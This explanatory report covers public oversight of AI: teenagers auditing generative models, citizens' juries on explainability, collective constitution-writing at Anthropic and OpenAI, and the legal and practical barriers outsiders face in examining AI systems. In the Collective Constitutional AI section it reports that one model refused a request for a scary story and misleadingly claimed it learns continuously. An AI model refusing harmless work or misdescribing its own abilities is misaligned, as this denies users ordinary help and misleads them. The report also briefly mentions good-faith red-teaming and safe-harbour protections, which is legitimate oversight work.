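A classmate can also fix a project the same afternoon, but users cannot themselves correct the commercial system that the researchers chose for a later workshop. *Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes this workshop, in which 14 teenagers of the same ages audited the generative model behind Effect House, TikTok's software for making filters. After exploring it freely, the teenagers decided to study how it depicts people in different occupations. They ran 1,200 tests and looked for changes in people's apparent race, gender and age. The teenagers themselves raised age, which professional audits rarely consider.

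The researchers also analysed the results and reached similar conclusions to the teenagers, although their counts differed slightly. This is encouraging evidence that teenagers can carry out a whole audit, but these teenagers had a great deal of help. The workshop ran for three and a half hours a day over two weeks, and the participants had already practised auditing that spring. The five-step procedure and Yu's poster describe the same summer workshop, so neither independently confirms the other.

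Teenagers can find faults with much less preparation. Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, asked 17 people aged 13 to 17 to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and its search suggestions. All of them managed to break a system, which meant getting an output they considered wrong or potentially harmful, or disagreed with. One girl who crocheted noticed that the garments in generated pictures had no recognisable stitches, and another who knew a lot about sharks spotted the wrong species. The researchers agreed with all 32 log entries in which participants said they had succeeded. However, many participants came from after-school science and technology programmes, and most had some experience of computing, so an ordinary class might find the task harder.

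### Skill and confidence

Halfway through the two-hour session, Solyst and colleagues gave a 15-minute lesson on fairness in AI. They showed biased results for searches such as "secretary", discussed who might suffer from them, and then asked the teenagers to try to break the same three systems again.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts about identity, such as race or gender | 11.4% | 48.4% |
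| Prompts that checked a fact | 16.7% | 4.7% |
| Problems that participants identified as harmful bias | 34.5% | 69.7% |
| Problems that participants identified as misinformation | 40.0% | 22.7% |

The lesson seems to have changed what the teenagers looked for, but this does not show that they became better at finding faults, and they checked facts far less often afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and the second round lasted only about half as long as the first. A teacher who wants a class to find many kinds of fault might let pupils explore before telling them about any particular kind.

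*We Are AI*, a free public course from New York University, offers adults a similar introduction in five 90-minute sessions for groups of up to 30 (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025). Participants learn from short videos and from one another, with a facilitator who doesn't need to be an expert. They write down recipes for chicken noodle soup and argue about which is best, to see why an algorithm can be "best" only for somebody's purposes. Later they try out a deliberately discriminatory hiring system at an invented company and discuss software that estimates the risk to children in possible abuse cases.

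The university ran the course for 15 of its staff in summer 2023 and for 26 at its Abu Dhabi campus that autumn. Many were librarians. Participants' average self-rated understanding of AI rose from 4.08 to 6.33 out of 10 in the first group and from 4.19 to 5.89 in the second, but only 30 of the 41 completed both surveys. Most still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate.

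These ratings measure confidence, which has some value because a claimant who thinks she can't understand AI may never question a decision. But the experiments on explanations found that people can feel they understand a system and still follow its mistakes. Some participants in *We Are AI* asked for concrete steps ordinary people could take, and Stoyanovich and colleagues plan to add a module on this.

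A researcher could measure skill by giving learners an unfamiliar system with a planted fault, before and after the course, and recording whether they find the fault and whether they report others that aren't there. Their results should be compared with those of people who have not yet taken the course. Repeating the test some months later would show whether the skill lasted. Of the studies described here, *Youth as Peer Auditors* comes closest, because participants had to work through auditing tasks in both interviews, but it had only 13 participants, too few to show what a typical class would learn.

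### What the international frameworks teach

In June 2026, the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. The AILit Framework lists 19 competences under four headings: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Each has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, with suggested classroom activities.

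One competence is close to auditing. At its advanced level, pupils should design their own criteria for evaluating an AI system and compare how it performs with different inputs and users. But in the activity suggested for this level, they describe and criticise each other's ideas for AI tools without testing any. The basic-level activity is nearer to an audit, because pupils compare a music system's recommendations for users with different tastes. Most of the other competences concern informed use, such as checking a chatbot's claims against reliable sources or deciding whether a task needs AI.

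Checking one answer is a different skill from testing a system. A pupil who looks up a chatbot's claim about a historical event can avoid repeating an error in her homework, but that does not tell her whether the chatbot makes more errors about some countries than others. To find that out, she would need to ask it many questions and make a fair comparison.

The OECD also plans to assess media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international tests of 15-year-olds. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) presents the first draft and proposes that pupils work with simulated search engines, social media and AI tools. Sample tasks include deciding whether AI generated an image, comparing sources, and choosing when to use a chatbot. These tasks test how well pupils judge content and make choices, but cover little about how to investigate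 an AI system.

PISA would measure what pupils can do instead of asking how confident they feel. Its simulated tools would also suit an audit task, since the designers could plant the same fault for every pupil and record how each one searched for it. The OECD has said it will revise the draft, so there is still time to add an audit task. International scores alone would not show whether AI lessons had caused any improvement, because countries differ in many other ways.

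### Teachers, equipment and consent

Vargas-Madriz and colleagues acknowledge that many schools lack devices, and that many training programmes leave teachers poorly prepared to teach media literacy. Auditing is even harder to teach, because teachers have to help pupils judge whether a difference could be due to chance. The researchers behind the TikTok workshops have since worked with computer science teachers to design lessons. *Youth as Advisors in Participatory Design* (Noh, Fields and colleagues, 2025) describes how three teenagers aged 16 to 18 advised that group for two hours. A history teacher working alone would lack the technical background and this kind of help.

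Teachers may know things that a technical auditor does not. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes four workshops in which 22 public school educators on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu helped design auditing tools. The educators were particularly worried about how AI represents local cultures, which a tester from elsewhere could easily misjudge.

A class can run the essay audit on one laptop, so a shortage of devices need not prevent it. A shortage of trained teachers is harder to overcome and could leave out the pupils with the most reason to learn. For example, Dutch officials used the SyRI fraud-detection system in poorer neighbourhoods, and schools in such places may be the least able to teach children how to question a score.

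Audits can also expose private information. Testing a filter requires a photograph, and an essay may reveal a pupil's health or immigration status, so invented essays and pictures that the school has permission to use are safer. Solyst and colleagues told participants not to enter personal details and excluded children under 13 because the systems had a minimum age of 13. In the TikTok workshops, guardians gave consent and the teenagers also agreed to take part. A pupil may find it harder to refuse in an ordinary lesson, where the teacher who asks also marks her work. A test for bias could also upset her, for example by producing an insulting picture of her ethnic group. A teacher can try the inputs beforehand, but the system may respond differently in the lesson.

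Schools without their own materials may rely on those from companies with products to sell. The international framework had support from CodeAI, a non-profit formerly called Code.org, whose past donors include Microsoft and Amazon. But the framework hardly promotes their products. It includes activities on AI's energy use and on how chatbots use flattery to keep people talking. Rowe (2026) explains in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that pupils should also learn when not to use AI. A company's influence may be easier to detect in what its lessons leave out. If a chatbot maker supplies free materials, a teacher can check whether any of the lessons have pupils test that chatbot against a competitor's.

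### Studying systems that pupils may not use

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that it affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the city's total. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students the same week. Mills Rodrigo (2026) notes in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that both districts had blocked ChatGPT soon after its release in 2022 and were moving away from those bans by August 2023.

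Walker (2026) reports in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* that parents complained schools were experimenting on children with unproven technology. Such complaints are also a form of public oversight, and parents do not need to audit a product before they object to it. A school can reasonably expect a supplier to show that its software helps children learn. But nobody learns from a general ban which products are faulty or what is wrong with them.

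Pupils can still study most of what matters about a system they are not allowed to use. In the essay audit, the class could choose the hypothesis, write the essays for the teacher to submit, and analyse the marks. However, pupils could not explore the system freely, which is how the teenagers in the TikTok workshop arrived at their question. A class could also analyse outputs collected by someone else. Rowe notes that the international framework includes offline activities.

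Schools could also have students build a small model. Penn GSE, the University of Pennsylvania's education school, describes a five-day workshop in which teenagers trained "babyGPTs" on 75,000 to 300,000 tokens (words or parts of words) they had selected. They could read everything the model had learned from, which no outsider can do with ChatGPT. However, a babyGPT is also generative AI, so a teacher would need to check whether the district's rules allow it. Its mistakes also reveal little about those of a commercial chatbot.

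New York's moratorium covers tools for pupils, so software that only teachers use could still influence a child's marks. The child would be affected by a system she is not allowed to use, and would have to rely on her teacher to test it.

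## What do panels of citizens add?

The pupils who tested the essay software could show that it lowered some marks, but they had no authority to decide how the school should mark essays. Citizens' panels deal with decisions of that kind, and their members usually do no testing themselves.

### How a panel works

Organisers typically send invitations to several thousand randomly chosen addresses. They then hold a second lottery among the people who accept, adjusted so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and similar characteristics. They often call a group of about 12 to 24 people a citizens' jury and a larger one a citizens' assembly. Ned Crosby of the Jefferson Center, an American organisation, devised the citizens' jury in 1971.

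Members hear from and question witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for one side. They then work in small groups with a facilitator, who tries to stop confident speakers from taking over. At the end they vote or write recommendations, and give their reasons. The body that commissioned the panel decides what to do with the results, an arrangement that usually counts as placation on Arnstein's ladder.

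A poll records what people think when asked, and many will never have considered the question. Frazier (2026), *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, introduces an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, by warning that polls on AI regulation indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals. A panel shows what a few people conclude after they have learned more and defended their views to others who disagree. Its conclusion doesn't predict how the wider public would answer a poll, because the rest of the public hasn't spent several days on the subject. A panel also doesn't reveal faults in an AI system, as a user audit can.

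### The British juries on explanations

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in England considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, commissioned the juries jointly with a patient safety research centre in Manchester. The ICO was working with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions.

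Each jury had 18 members and sat for five days, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. As van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) explain in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, the organisers recruited through advertisements, mainly on a job website, rather than by pure lottery. From the 451 applicants, they chose 36 who roughly matched the English population, including in how comfortable they were with automated decisions. Each juror received £500.

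According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), jurors heard one witness describe the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, another cover the law, and two argue for opposite sides. Three independent overseers checked the materials for bias. The jurors then chose among three invented systems for each of four uses of AI. System A was right 75 per cent of the time, and people could follow its reasoning from start to finish. System B was right 85 per cent of the time and showed which factors mattered, but not how. System C was right 95 per cent of the time and gave no explanation.

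| Use | A: 75% accurate, full explanation | B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | C: 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors cared most about a quick and correct result. One said of the kidney match, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". But a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to improve her next application or to challenge the decision. Jurors also doubted that a job had a single best candidate, so they saw less to gain from accuracy. In the criminal justice case, some jurors distrusted the data and wanted officers to be able to discuss the decision with the offender.

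These reasons are more useful to a regulator than the totals, because the regulator can apply them to uses that the juries never discussed. Survey participants in Nussberger's studies put accuracy first even where the stakes were high, and the jurors did the same for medicine but not for justice. The jurors' comments suggest that it also mattered whether the person could do anything with an explanation and whether the data were trustworthy.

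The results also differ from what professionals say they want. None of the jurors thought that every AI decision needed an explanation, whereas van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. However, nobody had asked the physicians to give up accuracy for it.

HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester, records that jurors and policymakers met in May 2019 to follow up on the findings. The ICO concluded that no single kind of explanation would suit every case, and proposed a list of types for organisations to choose from. Van der Veer and colleagues, two of whom worked at the ICO, say that the juries informed the final guidance. The guidance tells organisations to be transparent and accountable, and to consider the context and the effects on people. These principles are so general that the ICO might well have adopted them without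 the juries. The juries' influence is easier to see in the emphasis on context.

### The question and the count

The jurors had to accept a trade-off between accuracy and explanation. The ICO acknowledged that some experts consider this a false choice, because there are ways to explain very accurate systems. The 33 votes for an unexplained kidney match therefore do not show that patients would refuse an explanation if it did not make the match less accurate. All three options were automated systems, so jurors could not vote to leave the decision to a person.

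The choice of witnesses may have mattered too. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported stroke survivors. In the other two cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Organisers can reduce this problem by letting panel members call their own witnesses and reject the question, though rejecting it may leave the regulator without an answer.

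Thirty-six people are also too few to measure public opinion precisely. If the public were evenly divided, a random group of that size could easily be 16 percentage points out in either direction. The 20 votes for system B in recruitment are therefore weak evidence that most people would choose it, while 33 out of 36 would be a very unlikely result from an evenly divided public. The two juries also disagreed on recruitment. Manchester's votes split six to six, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose B. Jurors who discuss a question for days also influence one another, so their votes are not independent.

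A panel that isn't representative of the country can still be useful, provided nobody presents it as representative. When a decision mainly affects a particular group, organisers can recruit from that group, as Amsterdam did when it consulted a council of welfare recipients.

How votes are counted can decide the result even when no one's opinion changes. In the criminal justice case, system A got the most votes, with 15. But the eight jurors who chose C cared most about accuracy, so they probably preferred B to A. If they did, B would have beaten A head-to-head by 21 votes to 15. B would also have beaten C by 28 to 8 if A's supporters ranked B second.

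Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such methods. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose applying it throughout AI development, starting with whether to build a system and continuing through the choice of data, labels and training goals. They argue that deciding how a finished model should behave is only one part of collective control. The two best-known attempts to let the public influence a chatbot have dealt mainly with that part.

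### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. A model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training then makes similar answers more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than the many separate choices made by the crowdworkers who rate answers in ordinary training.

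In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to write and vote on principles. The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers could not match it by race, and they excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how the answers became training material:

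1. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The organisers supplied 21 examples to begin with. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. They also dropped requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as that the AI report illegal activity.
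3. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by how well it did in both.
4. The organisers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

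The third step scores each statement by group-aware consensus, which is the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other. If 86 per cent of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, which is above the cut-off of 0.723. A statement supported by 97 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller scores only 0.68 and is excluded, even though its overall support is slightly higher, at about 87 per cent.

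*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller of the two groups, but not a minority spread across both. If 5 per cent of each group rejected a statement and everyone else agreed, it would score 0.90. The people who rejected it might be the ones it affects most, such as users of screen readers.

The method also removed disagreements without settling them. One statement was that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another was that it should put personal liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups to be included in the constitution. A model will still face requests where these values conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

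### What changed in Anthropic's model

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and the other Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who compared them found them about equally helpful and harmless. In a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. But its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 points less like those of Americans, whatever their politics. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the difference reflects the public's wish for impartiality, and a model can follow people's rules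 without giving the answers they would give.

When a user asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model would not take a view. But other answers show some of the risks of voting on abstract principles. Participants had approved "Choose the response that is least scary", and the public's model refused a request for a scary story. Another principle favoured answers that indicate learning from mistakes. When a user asked whether the model could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to learn continuously, which could easily mislead someone who expected it to learn from the conversation. Participants might have worded these principles differently if they had seen such answers before voting.

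The researchers could not directly measure how well the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated this. The comparison is good evidence that changing the whole list changed the model, but it doesn't show which of the 75 principles had an effect. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights, drawn from the public's input to this project, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

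### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI started from answers instead of principles. Its models are supposed to follow the Model Spec, a public document about how they should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger effort that followed OpenAI's pilot studies with around 1,000 people. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

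Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

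The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it sounds. The ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. The comparison also measured how one model interprets the rules, and a model in ordinary use might not follow them.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model proposed changes and tested which ones brought the ranking closer to people's choices. The researcher's method caught subtler points, such as that participants in one conversation would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

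OpenAI's reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. They considered risks that participants had not seen, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. That is a sensible reason for review, but the process left OpenAI with the final say, and the company was least likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

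OpenAI changed its Model Spec as an immediate result of the exercise. It did not report testing a model before and after the changes, so the exercise provides less evidence of changed behaviour than Anthropic's. It did let people see concrete answers, which would have helped with the scary stories. OpenAI also says it is investing in this kind of public feedback. Repeating the exercise with some of the same prompts would show whether the gap between the company's rules and people's preferences had narrowed.

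Neither company's exercise was a full citizens' panel, because participants did not question witnesses or discuss the choices together. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion could produce more considered views.

### Assemblies beyond one company

Tang has argued for adding that discussion. In 2023, Tang and the Collective Intelligence Project introduced Alignment Assemblies, online forums where ordinary citizens could give their views on the uses and ethics of AI, according to Time. After an early assembly with OpenAI, Tang summed up the public's message in a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs: "nobody wants the opaqueness of just OpenAI randomly adjusting a monoculture for everyone". The organisers had not yet finished their report, so this was Tang's reading of the discussion. In another ministry transcript, Tang told OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba that worldwide deliberation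 would have to work at several levels and use assemblies of randomly selected people alongside other methods.

In *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green argue that no one can settle an AI system's values once and for all, and that people have to keep asking who gets a hearing, who is accountable, how to repair failures and when to stop a system. They propose many small AI systems that communities can inspect, correct and switch off. A care home could act on its residents' complaints much faster than an international assembly could. But if the home's assistant ran on another company's model, the residents could switch off the assistant but not change the model. Tang and Green accept that their approach does not replace work on the most advanced systems.

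The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and worldwide citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. In July 2026, the campaign published a white paper and took part in events in Geneva around the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, then sent recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September, it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. This work is preparatory, and the campaign has not yet shown that governments will change a decision in response to an assembly's recommendations.

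The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants an assembly to have a much larger role. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues that an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Independence would make its advice more credible, but it would still need governments or companies to enforce any limit it recommended.

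Fortune (2023) offers the Conference on the Future of Europe as a precedent. In 2021 and 2022, the conference combined four panels of 200 randomly selected Europeans with a multilingual website that had 5 million visitors. A world assembly of the same size, 800 members, would have about one member for every 10 million people, so many small countries would have none. Local assemblies could fill some of the gaps, but combining their conclusions would again raise the problem of counting.

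### Letting people question the rules themselves

Panel members depend heavily on the documents that organisers give them. AI-Voyager, a website from the University of North Carolina, could reduce that dependence by helping people find and ask questions about laws on AI. The site, described in *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,653 documents from city, state and national governments. A user can look up a bill, ask what it requires, open the passage behind an answer and draft an amendment.

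In one study, 24 people explored two AI bills that were new to them. When asked what they would change, participants mostly wanted to know how the bills would work, including what the bills covered and who would enforce them. Those are good questions for a legislator, and participants did not need legal training to raise them.

The citations made answers look well founded, but participants rarely opened the cited passages to check. Checking matters because the system found on average 83 per cent of the relevant passages on a test of 360 questions, and a missing passage might contain an exception. A panel could assign two members to check the source of every claim it relied on. The study did not cover the tools for drafting and publishing amendments, so it does not show that the website helps people change a law.

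### Does choosing the rules help to oversee the system?

Testers can measure a system against a rule only if the rule is specific enough. Two people could easily disagree about whether an answer is "most acceptable", the wording of one of the public's 75 principles for Anthropic's model. A recommendation that every rejected job applicant receive the main reasons for the decision is much easier to check, because an auditor can ask for the rejection letters.

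Panels can be specific about values as well. Suppose that a panel considers the benefits chatbot and decides that wrongly discouraging one eligible person is as bad as wrongly encouraging three ineligible ones. An auditor then puts the same 1,000 questions to two versions:

| | Eligible people discouraged | Ineligible people encouraged | Total errors | Errors weighted by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
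| Version 1 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 160 |
| Version 2 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 190 |

Version 2 makes fewer errors, but version 1 does better when the errors are weighted as the panel chose. The panel could not have produced the error counts by deliberating. When the contractor updates the chatbot, the auditor can repeat the test with the same weights without bringing the panel back.

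## What keeps outsiders from examining AI systems?

An auditor can put 1,000 questions to a benefits chatbot only if she knows it exists, can access it and won't lose her account for trying. She also has to tell real faults from chance results, and somebody has to pay for her time. Most measures that would make such audits easier would reduce somebody else's privacy, security or commercial secrecy, though often by less than operators suggest.

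### Finding out that a system exists

The cleaner knew she was typing to a chatbot, but a tenant whose landlord buys a score from a screening company may learn only that she was refused. She then has no reason to ask for a test of software she has never heard of.

Governments can require organizations to disclose their use of automated systems. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The law largely lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so the researchers could not tell whether employers that posted nothing were breaking the law or had nothing to report.

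Public registers don't help outsiders examine AI systems if departments fail to list their tools. The British government said in February 2024 that its departments would have to list their algorithmic tools, but in November *The Guardian* reported that none had registered any since. A finance office could enforce the rule quite easily by refusing to pay a supplier until its tool is listed.

A register entry reveals little secret information. A competitor cannot copy a product from its name and purpose. Agencies that look for fraud worry that people will learn to evade detection, but to do so they would need to know which facts raise their scores, and the entry need not list those facts.

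### Getting access

Anyone can question a public chatbot, but only landlords who pay for a tenant-scoring system can submit applications to it. An outsider who wants even black-box access has to find a landlord willing to help.

Companies also have models that the public cannot use. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. Testing the public chatbots does not show what these models can do. A company could disclose that a model exists, what staff use it for and how it did in tests, and give a few expert evaluators privileged access. This would be better than opening the model to everyone, which would give criminals the abilities that the company is holding back.

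For a system like the benefits chatbot, the agency could offer a test account with invented claimants. A benefits adviser could then try hundreds of cases without affecting real claims. Someone might use the account to learn how to get a false claim approved, so the agency would want to limit the number of tests and record who ran them.

Even with a test account, outsiders could not see what real claimants had asked. Only the logs show that, and outsiders have mostly obtained logs through discovery in lawsuits. The European Union has created another way to obtain a company's records.

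### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law that places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies have to assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or children. Article 40 gives researchers a right to data for studying those risks. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes for getting the data.

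Researchers who want data that is already public, such as posts anyone can read, apply to the company and do not need to work at a university. In the first year they met inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. But they have had some success in enforcing their right to this data. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International free access to public data before Hungary's elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X’s Data*). The European Commission has also fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA.

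Data that is not public includes logs of what a platform showed its users and records of its moderation decisions. The procedure for obtaining it is much longer:

1. The researchers check whether public data would answer their question.
2. They apply through an official website. They have to belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, justify each kind of data they want and show that they can keep it secure.
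3. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides. For most of the large services, that is Ireland's. The researchers' own national regulator can only give an opinion.
4. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request". The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it does not have the data or that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative.
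5. The researchers receive access on set terms. The regulator monitors whether they comply and can withdraw access at any time, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

Most applicants come from universities, but the non-profit AlgorithmWatch has asked Google for data on whether its AI-written search summaries draw readers away from other websites.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe their team's failed request for TikTok's internal moderation guidelines and for material that users had reported. The team, two computer scientists and a lawyer, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator refused, finding that they had failed five of seven criteria. They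 had not even proved that they were qualified researchers, because they had sent documents in a language the Irish authority does not officially use.

Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They prepared the request like a grant application, but now see it as a legal procedure and think a university should involve its lawyers and its data protection and security officers from the start. That is good advice for a university, but a community centre has no such officers. Under Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, a refused applicant has 14 days to ask for a review, and a lawyer makes that easier too.

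Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In a talk that September, almost a year after the application website opened, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had not yet approved any, as reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Some delay is reasonable for a new procedure that gives strangers access to personal records, but the right to non-public data remains untested until somebody receives data.

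The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) only partly covers chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and the extra duties apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the decision rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Whether the designation also covers ordinary chat is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Researchers therefore cannot yet rely on the DSA to study conversations that don't prompt a web search, such as those of a teenager who confides in a chatbot for months.

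If researchers do get the records, privacy will be a serious problem. Removing names protects people much less when the records describe their illness, their employer and their sister's divorce. Regulators can make researchers work in a secure system from which they cannot copy the records. But then peer reviewers may be unable to check the study, a difficulty Goanta and Iamnitchi expect with the most sensitive data. The law would not help the cleaner in any case, since a state agency's chatbot has far fewer than the 45 million users the law requires.

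### Account bans, lawsuits and the safe harbour proposal

AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or collect outputs automatically. Someone testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon types the same words as someone who wants to make one, and the company may suspend both users. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of film stills. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

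Testers also worry about anti-hacking law. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and for years it was unclear whether that included breaking a website's terms. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case about researchers who wanted to test hiring sites for discrimination using fake jobseekers, a federal judge decided that it did not. The Supreme Court also read the statute narrowly the following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. An ordinary tester therefore probably faces little risk of prosecution. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, it is unclear whether racial bias counts as a security flaw, and a layperson would need a lawyer to explain the law.

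*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue them. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend their accounts for this testing. The company could let an independent body, such as a university, decide who qualifies, or it could offer a fair appeal to people it has suspended.

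Some companies have already given selected researchers early access or free computing. Longpre and colleagues call such programs useful first steps but want protection that depends less on a company's goodwill.

Since then, companies have offered some of this protection within programmes they control. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic began inviting researchers to look for general methods of defeating its safeguards, with rewards of up to $15,000. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard promise that its customers can adopt to protect good-faith AI research. This is closer to the legal safe harbour, but it protects only people testing the systems of companies that adopt it.

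The drawback is that criminals can also claim to be researchers. A company that must hold a hearing before suspending anyone cannot quickly stop a person who is extracting instructions for a nerve agent. Vetting reduces the danger, but it could easily exclude the benefits adviser, who has no university to vouch for her. A company could vet only people who want to test for dangerous content, and let anyone look for bias or wrong answers about housing benefit.

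Trade secrecy is a legal barrier that stops outsiders from getting documents even when nobody objects to their tests. Freedom of information laws, for example, often let an agency withhold a supplier's trade secrets. An agency has the most power to prevent this before it signs the contract, when it can insist on the right to test the product and publish the error rates. Some suppliers may respond by charging more or deciding not to bid, although error rates reveal much less about how a product works than its code would.

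### Telling a fault from a fluke

A chatbot can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one partly at random, so two runs can diverge after a few words and reach opposite conclusions.

A single screenshot of a chatbot's mistake is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how often the chatbot makes that mistake. If a benefits chatbot gets a certain question wrong once in 1,000 tries, and 1,000 people ask it, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them receives a wrong answer. If that person posts a screenshot, it looks the same as one from a chatbot that is wrong half the time, because readers don't see the correct answers other people received. A screenshot may also leave out an earlier message that caused the mistake.

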